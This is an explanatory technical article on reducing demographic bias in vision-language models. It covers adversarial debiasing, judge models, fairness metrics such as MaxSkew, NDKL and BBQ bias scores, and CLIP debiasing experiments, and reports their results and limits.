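# Adversarial Training and Judge Models as Ways to Reduce Demographic Bias in Vision-Language Models

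## The two remedies and how bias is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) processes images and text together, either by scoring how well a picture and a sentence match or by writing text about the picture. Developers train VLMs on very large collections of captioned web images, and the models learn the stereotypes in them. A VLM may then treat people differently by gender, race, age or another protected attribute, which is a demographic characteristic that should not affect the output. Adversarial debiasing tries to remove this bias during training. Judge models work later, on text the VLM has already written.

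In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) showed 420 cropped face photographs to five open-source VLMs and asked each model to pick the person's occupation from a list of 32 and, in some runs, to explain the choice. The photographs covered 14 combinations of race and gender, with 30 faces for each. A cropped face gives almost no information about whether someone owns a business, but the models chose "Business Owner" more often for men, and "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often for women. One small model, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, cited a smile both when it labelled a man an engineer and when it labelled a woman a homemaker.

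An adversary would be used only during training, before the finished model was given these photographs. The developer trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the main model's outputs or internal representations, while adjusting the main model to make the adversary fail. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a general version in which each update lowers the main model's error and raises the adversary's. In the occupation task, the adversary would receive the model's scores for the 32 labels and predict whether the photograph shows a man or a woman. If even a good adversary does no better than chance, the scores contain no usable information about gender.

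A judge model would act on the explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B, another of the five models, chose "Homemaker" for one picture and cited a pink shirt and a relaxed look. A judge can flag that rationale as stereotyped, and a developer can then discard it, give it less weight or train on the judge's score. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on text-only models in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*. They had GPT-4o score every reasoning step for bias from 0 to 4, then removed each step that scored above 0. The bias involving the smile is harder to catch because "smiling" is innocent in either rationale. It appears only when someone compares the two, which a judge reading one rationale at a time cannot do.

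### Encoders and generative models

In an image-text encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, one half turns an image into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The model outputs the similarity between the two vectors, computed as a dot product. To search a photo collection for "business owner", a user encodes the phrase, scores every picture against it and takes the highest-scoring ones. A generative VLM such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL connects an image encoder to a large language model and answers in free text.

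*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) debiased CLIP with an adversary that predicted the gender of the person in an image from the image's similarity scores for queries such as "a photo of a smart person". The main method froze CLIP's image and text encoders and trained only a few extra vectors placed in front of the text query. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so a correction attached to the text query would be lost.

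A correction inside the image encoder would remain when a developer joins the encoder to a language model, but it would not correct bias in the language model or bias that arises from joining the two. Joining them does seem to add bias. Chen, Cai and colleagues, in *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, compared generative VLMs with the language models inside them and found more bias in the combined systems. Judge models, by contrast, cannot assess an encoder on its own, because it writes no rationale for them to read.

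### Three meanings of "adversarial training"

Papers on bias use "adversarial training" for three different practices. In one of them, adversarial debiasing, the adversary is a network that predicts a protected attribute. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones.

Robustness researchers use "adversarial training" to mean altering training images slightly, in whatever way is most likely to cause a mistake, and training the model to answer correctly anyway. The aim is to keep the model's output stable under attack, and no network predicts anyone's gender. Specialists confuse the two meanings too. Berg and colleagues cite a robustness paper, *To be robust or to be fair*, alongside work on attribute adversaries.

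The term "adversarial training" is also used more loosely for training on deliberately difficult or counterfactual examples, such as images of one scene in which only the person's race or gender changes. Howard and colleagues have used counterfactual examples to reduce intersectional bias in VLMs. This approach may well help, but it does not need an adversary network, and its successes are not evidence that attribute adversaries work.

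### Comparing groups

Fairness has several definitions, and a model can satisfy one while failing another. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute, so the model must give the label to the same share of each group. Equalized odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, requires independence only among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no label, that means equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. A performance gap is the difference in accuracy between groups; *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) calls a gap of zero "equality of accuracy".

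Take an invented test with 100 men, of whom 40 own a business, and 100 women, of whom 20 do. Three models label the business owners:

| Men / women | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled "business owner" | 40 / 20 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 20 |
| Owners labelled correctly | 100% / 100% | 75% / 100% | 60% / 60% |
| Non-owners labelled wrongly | 0% / 0% | 0% / 12.5% | 10% / 10% |
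| Accuracy | 100% / 100% | 90% / 90% | 78% / 84% |

Model A makes no mistakes but falls short of demographic parity by 20 percentage points because the groups actually differ. Model B achieves parity with no performance gap by missing a quarter of the male owners and mislabelling ten women, so it fails equalized odds. Model C satisfies equalized odds and has a performance gap of 6 points.

The choice of definition also determines the adversary's inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the adversary receives only the model's prediction when the goal is demographic parity. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so training penalises only the information about gender that the label does not already provide.

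Desai and colleagues measured how unevenly the labels were distributed. They could not measure accuracy because nobody knows the real occupations of the people in their photographs.

### Ranked search results: MaxSkew and NDKL

Encoders mostly rank images, and their evaluation borrows two measures from recruitment search. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed them at LinkedIn. Skew compares a group's share of the top k results with a desired share:

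Skew@k = ln(actual share / desired share)

If a query returns 70 men in the top 100 results and the desired number is 50, the skew is ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 for women. MaxSkew is the largest skew of any group, here 0.34, and the ideal is 0. Berg and colleagues measured an average gender MaxSkew of 0.233 over the top 1,000 results for one standard version of CLIP before any debiasing. If the desired share is half, a single query with that MaxSkew would return about 63 results in 100 from the favoured gender.

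MaxSkew depends on the cut-off k. Normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) covers the whole list instead. At every position i it compares the make-up of the results so far, D_i, with the desired make-up, D, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It then averages the results with more weight on early positions:

NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ d_KL(D_i ‖ D) / log₂(i + 1)

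Z is the sum of the weights. With 70 men and 30 women in the first 100 results, the divergence at that position is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082. A list that alternates between men and women still scores slightly above zero, since the first result has to be one or the other. NDKL also doesn't show which gender a list favours, because swapping the men and women in a list leaves its value unchanged.

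Both measures take the desired share as given. An even split is a reasonable target for "a photo of a smart person" but would be wrong for "19th century dockworker", an example from Berg and colleagues. They restrict their method to queries that should be unrelated to demographics.

### BBQ and BBQ-V

The usual test for models that answer questions is *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a text-only set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. Each item describes two people from different groups. In one, a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is "Who is bad at math?" The context is ambiguous, so the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the boy asked to move up to advanced maths while the girl was scared of failing, which makes "the girl" correct. Other versions swap the two roles, so the facts contradict the stereotype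 as often as they fit it. Each context also comes with the reverse question, "Who is good at math?", to distinguish stereotyping from a habit of answering "the girl".

Parrish and colleagues report accuracy and a bias score. For disambiguated questions the bias score is

s_dis = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

and it runs from −1, where every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, where every answer follows it. For ambiguous questions they compute the same expression and multiply it by the error rate:

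s_amb = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1]

Because of this multiplication, a model's bias score can fall even when its errors lean towards the stereotype as much as before. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, picks the stereotyped answer 16 times and the opposite one 4 times. Its accuracy is 80% and its bias score is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A developer then makes the model more cautious, and the counts become 90, 8 and 2. The errors still favour the stereotype four to one, but accuracy rises to 90% and the bias score halves to 0.06.

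On ambiguous questions, the fair answer is also the correct one, so accuracy and fairness tend to rise together by construction, and perfect accuracy forces the bias score to zero. Improvement in both on these questions is no evidence that debiasing worked without making the model worse in other ways, since a model that answers "unknown" to everything would score perfectly on them.

Disambiguated questions reveal whether a model answers "unknown" by default. Chen and colleagues built an image version of BBQ and tested 28 generative VLMs on it. GPT-4o correctly answered 99.4% of the ambiguous questions that combined image and text, but only 24.5% of the disambiguated ones, largely because it kept answering "unknown" after the text had made the answer clear. The open-source LLaVA-1.6-13B showed the opposite pattern, with 9.0% correct on ambiguous questions and 80.9% on disambiguated ones. Gemini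 2.5 Flash scored 94.2% and 85.9%, so a model can do well on both.

Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues (2025) introduced BBQ-V, the image benchmark that several later studies use, under the name *SB-Bench*. It pairs 14,144 questions with 4,497 real photographs in which the faces are blurred. The main test uses ambiguous, open-ended questions, and a judge model scores the answer and rationale together. There are also supplementary multiple-choice and disambiguated versions. Generative VLMs got fairer scores when Narnaware and colleagues withheld the image, which fits the finding that adding vision adds bias. *Melange* (2026), a newer set of synthetic images based on BBQ, has only ambiguous items, so it measures whether a model abstains but cannot detect a stereotype that overrides a known answer.

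Papers define "bias score" differently, so comparisons between them need care. Parrish and colleagues' score is best at zero. For ambiguous questions, Wu and colleagues report the share of answers other than "unknown" that are non-stereotyped, so higher is better. Chen and colleagues report stereotyped answers as a share of all answers because, they argue, the original formula distorts results for models that often abstain. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) use the term for a judge's severity rating from 1 to 100.

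### Scores, decisions and accuracy

Any claim that a remedy works therefore involves three questions: did a bias score fall, did decisions change, and did accuracy hold?

Changing the prompt can lower a bias score without any change to the model. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) ran BBQ on the text-only model Llama 3.2 (3B) under 22 combinations of prompts, and the bias score for age in ambiguous contexts ranged from 0.11 to 0.32. A debiasing method that lowered the score by that much would appear to work.

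A model's scores can change without changing its decisions. A shift in probability often leaves the final answer the same, so Parrish and colleagues counted chosen answers, whereas an earlier benchmark had compared probabilities. Similarly, an encoder's MaxSkew over the top 1,000 images can improve while the first page of results changes little. *FairLens* (2026), which tests eight generative VLMs, reports a demographic parity gap for multiple-choice answers and a separate judge-based bias rate for free text.

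El Kady and colleagues compressed the generative VLM Gemma-4-12B to 4-bit precision to save memory and ran it on the text questions of BBQ. The judge's average bias score improved from 2.84 to 2.24, but accuracy dropped from 91.8% to 84.75%. Someone who looked only at the bias score would have concluded that compression makes the model fairer.

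## What theory says an adversary can and cannot remove

Adversarial debiasing trains three networks together. An encoder turns each input into a vector, the representation. A task head predicts the label from that vector, for example a person's occupation, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute from it. The encoder and the task head make up the main model. The two sides have opposing objectives:

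Main model: minimise L_task − λ × L_adv

Adversary: minimise L_adv

L_task and L_adv are average prediction errors, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a network gave to the correct answer. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the adversary's error counts relative to the task error. This is a minimax problem because the main model is trained to raise L_adv while the adversary is trained to lower it. The goal of training is to reach a point where neither network can improve by changing its own weights.

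### One training step

Take a batch of photographs, each with an occupation label and a gender label. The encoder computes a vector for every photograph, the task head predicts the occupations and the adversary predicts the genders. The software then works backwards through the networks to compute gradients, which show how much each loss changes when a weight changes slightly. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) sets out the updates that follow, with μ as the step size:

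- Task head: θ_y ← θ_y − μ × ∂L_task/∂θ_y
- Adversary: θ_d ← θ_d − μλ × ∂L_adv/∂θ_d
- Encoder: θ_f ← θ_f − μ × (∂L_task/∂θ_f − λ × ∂L_adv/∂θ_f)

The task head and the adversary learn in the ordinary way, and only the encoder's update reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) does this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the encoder's vector forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so standard training software can run the whole step in one pass.

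Suppose raising one encoder weight lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.8. The weight helps predict occupation, but it also makes gender easier to predict. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1, so the weight still rises, though slowly. With λ = 1, the gradient is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the weight falls, which raises the task loss.

At λ = 0.5, then, the update makes the adversary more accurate. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by first subtracting the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Their update for the main model follows

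∇L_task − proj(∇L_task onto ∇L_adv) − α∇L_adv

where α plays the role of λ. A small step in this direction cannot lower the adversary's loss.

### From representations to predictions

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought the method to fairness. They trace adversarial learning to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, and were inspired by domain adaptation, where the adversary predicts which dataset an example came from. Their adversary receives the representation, and they aim for demographic parity. They tested the method on census and hospital records. They also used an adversary to remove printed text from photographs of faces, and left the harder problem of removing gender from a face for later work.

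A debiased representation is attractive because other people can build their own classifiers on it. Edwards and Storkey proved a limited guarantee about the demographic parity gap of those classifiers, which is the difference in positive rates between the two groups. Among the classifiers the adversary can express, the one with the largest gap sets an upper bound for the rest. The guarantee does not apply if the adversary is a small network and someone later builds a large one on the representation. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* similarly says that the adversary's class of functions should include the task head's for the paper's own theoretical guarantee to hold.

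Zhang and colleagues moved the adversary to the model's output in 2018, which made it easy to choose a fairness criterion. Adding the true label to the adversary's inputs changes the target from demographic parity to equalized odds. Training the adversary only on people who really do own a business changes the target to equal true-positive rates, known as equality of opportunity. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) found that training the adversary on a sample balanced between the groups worked much better than using a random one. The objective has changed little since, and Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) use it on a text-only classifier in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*.

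The proof behind Zhang and colleagues' method uses the lowest loss an adversary can reach without useful information. If half the people in the data are women, that loss is a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693. Any information about gender in the predictions would let the best possible adversary score below 0.693, so if it cannot, the predictions are independent of gender. The same argument applies to equalized odds, but among people with the same true label.

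The proof holds only if the adversary has reached its optimum. To show that training leads to a fair model, Zhang and colleagues also assume that both the model and the adversary converge and that the adversary's loss has a mathematically convenient form. They acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet these assumptions.

They tested equalized odds on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records, using logistic regression to predict who earns more than $50,000:

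| | Men, before / after | Women, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Lower earners labelled as high earners | 9.2% / 7.0% | 2.5% / 6.5% |
| High earners missed | 36.7% / 43.5% | 44.9% / 44.6% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Decisions did change here, but the gaps in error rates closed mostly because errors rose in whichever group had fewer of them. The debiased model still gave the high-income label to 21.9% of men and 11.8% of women, which equalized odds permits when the true rates of high income differ between the groups.

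A model trained with an adversary on its output can still use the protected attribute. In a synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the attribute r and a measurement u that tends to be higher when r is 1. Ordinary training produced a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r, while training with an adversary produced 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The second model uses r to cancel the part of u that depends on r, which it could not do if the developer had deleted r from the data.

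### The trivial solution

The easiest way for an encoder to defeat any adversary is to map every photograph to the same vector. The adversary then has nothing to learn from, and its loss stays at 0.693. Such a model also satisfies demographic parity perfectly, since it treats everyone identically, but it is useless. Edwards and Storkey point out that their objective allows this solution unless something else constrains the representation.

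In a classifier, the task loss is that constraint, because a constant vector cannot predict occupations. Edwards and Storkey add a reconstruction loss, which penalises the encoder when another network cannot rebuild the input from the representation. This protects information that the current task doesn't need but a later one might.

An image-text encoder has no single task, so an adversarial loss alone can destroy what makes it useful. Berg and colleagues therefore also train with CLIP's original image-text matching loss. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) debiases CLIP without an adversary, but it also adds a reconstruction loss and a matching loss, because debiasing alone changes the text vectors enough to lose their meaning.

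A second loss helps only if λ leaves it enough influence, and the encoder and adversary are hard to keep in balance. Edwards and Storkey explain that a very accurate adversary gives the encoder weak gradients, while a poor one gives it uninformative gradients. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above about 90% and pausing the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%. Zhang and colleagues increased α gradually because otherwise their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds.

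### Leakage

Developers cannot check a trained adversary against the best possible one. They see only that its accuracy is near chance, which could mean that the attribute is gone or that this adversary failed to find it. To distinguish between these explanations, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, froze the encoder after adversarial training and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. If the attacker does better than chance on new examples, the attribute has leaked.

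The encoder was a small recurrent network that read only the text of tweets. The tasks included predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and predicting whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were race, gender and age, each with two categories. The race labels came from a statistical model that used the author's words and location, so they partly reflect dialect. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the adversary.

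| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary used | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

The adversary itself finished at around 50% in every row. For sentiment and race, it finished at 49.0%, while the attacker did even better on tweets not used in the adversarial training, at 59.7%. Adversarial training removed more than half of the usable signal about race in the sentiment task, but very little of the signal about gender.

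Even at 56% accuracy on balanced data, the attacker's positive rates for the two groups differ by 12 percentage points. A classifier built on the same vectors could therefore have a demographic parity gap of 12 points. At 63.1% accuracy, the possible gap is 26 points.

A likely reason for the result is that the encoder changes at every step while the adversary trains, so information can shift to a form the current adversary does not detect, whereas the attacker trains on fixed vectors. Overfitting does not explain the result, because attackers also recovered the attributes from the training data.

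Strengthening the adversary helped only somewhat. In the sentiment task, using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy at recovering race to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. Raising λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to 50.0%, no better than guessing. An adversary with 5,000 hidden units instead of 300 made age slightly easier to recover than it had been with no adversary.

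Later results on text are mostly consistent with this. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, reduced bias further by encouraging several adversaries to rely on different features. They too note that independently trained attackers can generally still detect the attribute after standard adversarial removal. An attacker can also transform debiased representations to make the attribute easier to infer, as *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) describes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that nonlinear classifiers could partly recover protected attributes from language models even after adversarial fine-tuning. Their alternative replaces the adversary with a direct statistical measure of dependence, which avoids training two networks against each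 other.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) reported better results for images. An adversary applied to the intermediate layers of an image model effectively removed gender information from them. Another version hid parts of the picture itself, so that people could see which regions had revealed gender. The amount of leakage found in text may therefore not carry over to VLMs. But the text results do show that an adversary's own accuracy is poor evidence of removal in any model, so a study should report how well a newly trained attacker can recover the information.

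### The cost of demographic parity

Even a perfect adversary can force a model to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates in the two groups, and p₀ and p₁ are the base rates, meaning the share of each group that truly has the label.

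Suppose the base rates are 60% in one group and 30% in the other. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the label to the same share, q, of both groups. If q is 45%, the first group receives too few labels by 15 percentage points and the second receives too many by 15, so the classifier is wrong about at least 15% of each group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and q. The two distances add up to at least 30 percentage points for any q, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

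The business-owner example in the previous section shows that the bound can be reached. The base rates were 40% and 20%, and Model B achieved parity with a 10% error rate in each group, the minimum the bound allows.

The bound does not depend on group sizes, so overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. If the group with a base rate of 0.6 makes up 90% of the population, a classifier with q = 0.6 could make no mistakes in that group. The minority would then have an error rate of 30%, but the overall error rate would be only 3%.

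Partial parity relaxes the bound. If the classifier keeps a demographic parity gap of 0.1, the minimum falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Zhao and Gordon trained a network with an adversary on the Adult data, where the base rates for men and women are 0.310 and 0.113:

| Weight on the adversary | Demographic parity gap | Sum of group error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
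| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

Most of the gap disappeared while overall error rose by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added another 3.5 points of error but barely reduced the gap further.

The theorem rules out a perfect classifier under full parity, but it does not imply that debiasing must make an imperfect one worse. Here, the ordinary model's group errors already summed to 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197 that full parity requires.

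The bound falls to zero when the base rates are equal, and it does not apply to equalized odds, which a perfect classifier always satisfies. The base rates come from the dataset's labels, so if those labels are biased, some of the "errors" may be corrections. A query such as "a photo of a smart person" usually has no true label, so any performance lost to debiasing has to be measured on other tasks, such as matching ordinary captions to pictures.

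Unequal base rates cause another problem when debiasing a representation. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied LEACE, a formula that removes an attribute from finished vectors without an adversary. On the data used to fit LEACE, no linear classifier can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess, which is the result a perfect linear adversary would enforce. He and colleagues proved that when base rates are unequal, this guarantee conflicts with hiding the attribute among people who share the same true label.

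The reason is that the base rates differ, at 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Any linear score computed from the vectors has an average a for people with the label and b for people without it. If the attribute is hidden among people with the same label, a and b are the same in both groups. The overall group averages are then 0.6a + 0.4b and 0.3a + 0.7b, which are equal only if a = b. But then the score's average no longer distinguishes people with the label from people without it. A developer must therefore give up the linear signal for the task or accept one of the two kinds of leakage.

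He and colleagues tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. In all four models, the sensitive attribute was still detectable after LEACE among people with the same task label. A check that pools everyone can miss this, and the difference between the pooled and within-label results was larger when the two attributes were more closely associated.

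### From representations to behaviour

If a representation carried no information about gender, no model that used only that representation could make decisions that varied with gender. In practice, debiasing leaves some information behind, and theory is then much less informative. If an attacker can still predict gender from the representation, a classifier could use that information, but the task head might ignore it. An adversary could also remove most of the information without changing the decisions, if the task head relies mainly on what remains. These cases can be distinguished only by measuring the decisions.

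In generative VLMs, the language model that reads the image vectors is usually far more complex than the adversary, so Edwards and Storkey's guarantee does not cover it. The language model also receives the user's text, which can reveal the attribute that the encoder was supposed to hide, as in a question about "the woman in the picture."

The theory also covers only the attribute that the adversary predicts. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared the original CLIP with DebiasCLIP, a version debiased for gender. DebiasCLIP showed less gender bias, but it associated positive words more strongly with white people and significantly less strongly with South East Asians of both genders.

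## Experiments with adversarial training on image-text encoders

In 2022, Berg and colleagues ran an experiment on CLIP that set the pattern for adversarial debiasing of image-text encoders. They assumed that a developer cannot afford to retrain such a model and has no access to its original training data. They kept CLIP frozen and trained only a few thousand parameters, which took about three hours on one graphics processor.

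### Two extra tokens in the query

CLIP's text encoder splits a query into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a vector before processing the sequence. Berg and colleagues added two vectors to the front of the sequence and adjusted only those. The image vectors stay the same, so a search service can compute them once and store them.

The training data came from FairFace, a collection of cropped faces with labels for gender, race and age. One round of training works like this:

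1. CLIP scores a batch of 256 faces against ten queries, such as "a photo of a smart person". The other adjectives are good, evil, dumb, attractive, unattractive, lawful, criminal, friendly and unfriendly.
2. The adversary, a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units, receives the ten scores for each face and predicts the person's gender.
3. The software updates either the adversary, to improve its predictions, or the two tokens, to make them worse.

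The adversary trains alone for two passes through the data. After that, the two sides take turns every ten batches.

To avoid the trivial solution, Berg and colleagues added CLIP's own contrastive loss, which is low when each photograph in a batch scores higher with its own caption than with the others. In the notation of the previous section, the tokens minimise

λ × L_match − L_adv

where L_match is the contrastive loss, computed on captioned photographs from the Flickr30K dataset. Here λ is the weight on matching, not on the adversary, and Berg and colleagues set it to 0.05.

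They tested gender bias on FairFace faces that they had not used in training, with additional adjectives and differently worded queries. To check general performance, they measured how often CLIP ranked the right Flickr photograph among the top five for its caption:

| Training of the tokens | MaxSkew (top 1,000) | Approximate share of the favoured gender | NDKL | Right photograph in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
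| Original CLIP, no tokens | 0.233 | 63% | 0.104 | 85.9% |
| Adversary only | 0.073 | 54% | 0.021 | 64.2% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 64% | 0.104 | 90.6% |
| Both | 0.113 | 56% | 0.036 | 88.5% |

The bias measures, MaxSkew and NDKL, assume that half the results should be women. Training with the adversary alone cut MaxSkew by 69% and NDKL by 80%, but retrieval performance fell by a quarter. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test of recognising everyday objects and animals, fell from 66.5% to 54.3%. Joint training cut MaxSkew by 52% and NDKL by 65%, less than the adversary alone, but kept performance close to the original. Retrieval performance rose by 3%, and accuracy on ImageNet, a larger object-recognition test, fell by about 1% from its original 68.1%.

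The rise in retrieval performance is slightly misleading. The contrastive loss and the retrieval test both use Flickr captions, so some improvement was likely even without debiasing. Compared with tokens trained with only the contrastive loss, which are a better baseline, adding the adversary lowered retrieval performance by about two percentage points.

Much of the performance loss in the adversary-only version came from the added tokens. When Berg and colleagues added two untrained tokens to each query, retrieval dropped from 85.9% to 70.1% before any debiasing. They conclude that the tokens, not the adversarial learning, explain the lost performance. This is mostly right for retrieval, where the tokens account for roughly three quarters of the drop, but adversarial training lowered it by another six points.

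Training more of the model made the measured bias much worse. Using the adversarial loss alone, Berg and colleagues also tried adjusting the final projection layers, the last layers of the text encoder, and the last layers of both encoders. MaxSkew rose to between 0.64 and 0.69. With two genders and a desired share of half, the highest possible value is ln 2, or 0.693, so the top 1,000 results for a typical query were almost all of one gender. Adjusting both encoders also reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy to 6.6%. Keeping the number of trainable values small saves money, but it also seems to be essential to the method.

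Before debiasing, MaxSkew also varied with the image encoder, from 0.185 to 0.233 across four versions of CLIP. Berg and colleagues debiased the version with the highest value. Joint training lowered its MaxSkew by 0.12, more than twice the difference between the highest and lowest values.

### Labels, new faces and other attributes

The strongest sign that CLIP's decisions changed comes from a labelling test. Berg and colleagues used CLIP to choose a label for each FairFace picture from a list containing race and gender descriptions, four animal terms, and the labels "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The original model gave one of the crime labels to 26.9% of white faces, 8.8% of Middle Eastern faces and 3.0% of Black faces. With tokens trained to hide gender, these rates fell to 14.9%, 4.5% and 1.7%. Animal labels rose from 0.2% to 0.8% for both Black and white faces.

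These are changes in the model's answers, and most are improvements. But Berg and colleagues did not run the labelling test with untrained tokens, which also alter CLIP's answers, so it is unclear how much of the change the adversary caused.

They also tested the tokens on UTKFace, another collection of faces. Tokens trained on FairFace lowered MaxSkew there by 37% but raised NDKL by 17%. Neither figure means much, because the original CLIP had almost no bias to remove on UTKFace. Its MaxSkew was only 0.034, which means about 52 in 100 results were from the favoured gender. A randomly ordered list of 1,000 pictures from an evenly split collection would have a MaxSkew of about 0.025 on average.

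In the reverse test, tokens trained on UTKFace lowered MaxSkew on FairFace by only 8% and raised NDKL by 4%. Berg and colleagues suggest that training set size may be the reason, since FairFace's training set is about four times larger than UTKFace's.

Training against gender also reduced racial bias on FairFace, by 40% on MaxSkew and 45% on NDKL. Racial bias started out much higher, at a MaxSkew of 0.549. Assuming the target is an equal share for each of the seven racial groups, about 14%, the most favoured group fell from roughly 25% of the results to 20%. This side effect is not dependable, as the DebiasCLIP example in the previous section showed.

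In both transfer tests, gender bias on FairFace fell by 69%, which is the figure for the adversary-only tokens. The results therefore do not show how well the joint version, which a developer would want to use, transfers to new data.

Berg and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested only pictures of faces, treated gender as binary and did not examine combinations such as age and gender. They also did not test for what they call allocational harms, such as a recruiter passing over candidates because of their order in search results. Because the image encoder is frozen, the image vectors still contain all the gender information they had before.

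The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) cites later evidence that altering only the text side, such as the query, can weaken the match between images and text.

### Correcting the image vectors

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, changed the other half of the encoder. Their method leaves the text side alone and adds a learned correction, called a residual, to each image vector:

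debiased vector = original vector + R(original vector)

R is a single linear layer, and CLIP stays frozen. Users can later search or classify the images with the debiased vectors, without adding anything to the query.

The adversary is a classifier that predicts race, gender and age together. Seth and colleagues trained it on CLIP's original vectors, then froze it so that it did not adapt while they trained the residual against it. They also tried training the two together, as Berg and colleagues did, but this did not converge. For captions with positive meanings, the jointly trained version had roughly double the MaxSkew of the original CLIP.

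The residual has three training goals: keeping the debiased vector close to the original, raising the classifier's cross-entropy, and lowering the probability of the classifier's top answer. The third is necessary because maximising cross-entropy alone favours flipping the classifier's answer, and a flipped answer reveals gender just as well as a correct one. For example, if the classifier correctly gives a 95% probability that a picture shows a woman, its cross-entropy is 0.05. Reducing that probability to 50% raises the loss to 0.69, but reducing it to 5%, so that the classifier predicts a man with 95% probability, raises the loss to 3.0.

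Seth and colleagues saw such flips when they used cross-entropy alone. In their final version, cross-entropy has a weight of 0.0001, while the other two goals each have a weight of 1. Flipping might also explain why Berg and colleagues got nearly single-gender results when they trained larger parts of CLIP.

Seth and colleagues trained on 86,700 FairFace pictures. They tested on other FairFace pictures and on PATA, a dataset they built because a cropped face gives no reason for a caption to fit or not. PATA contains 4,934 photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene, each with positive and negative captions. For someone at a computer, the captions include "photo of a software professional" and "photo of a cyber-criminal". The table shows MaxSkew for CLIP before and after debiasing, over the top 1,000 results for FairFace and the top 100 for PATA:

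| Attribute and type of caption | FairFace, before / after | PATA, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, positive | 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| Gender, negative | 0.36 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Race, positive | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.26 / 0.23 |
| Race, negative | 0.84 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| Age, positive | 0.48 / 0.14 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Age, negative | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.12 |

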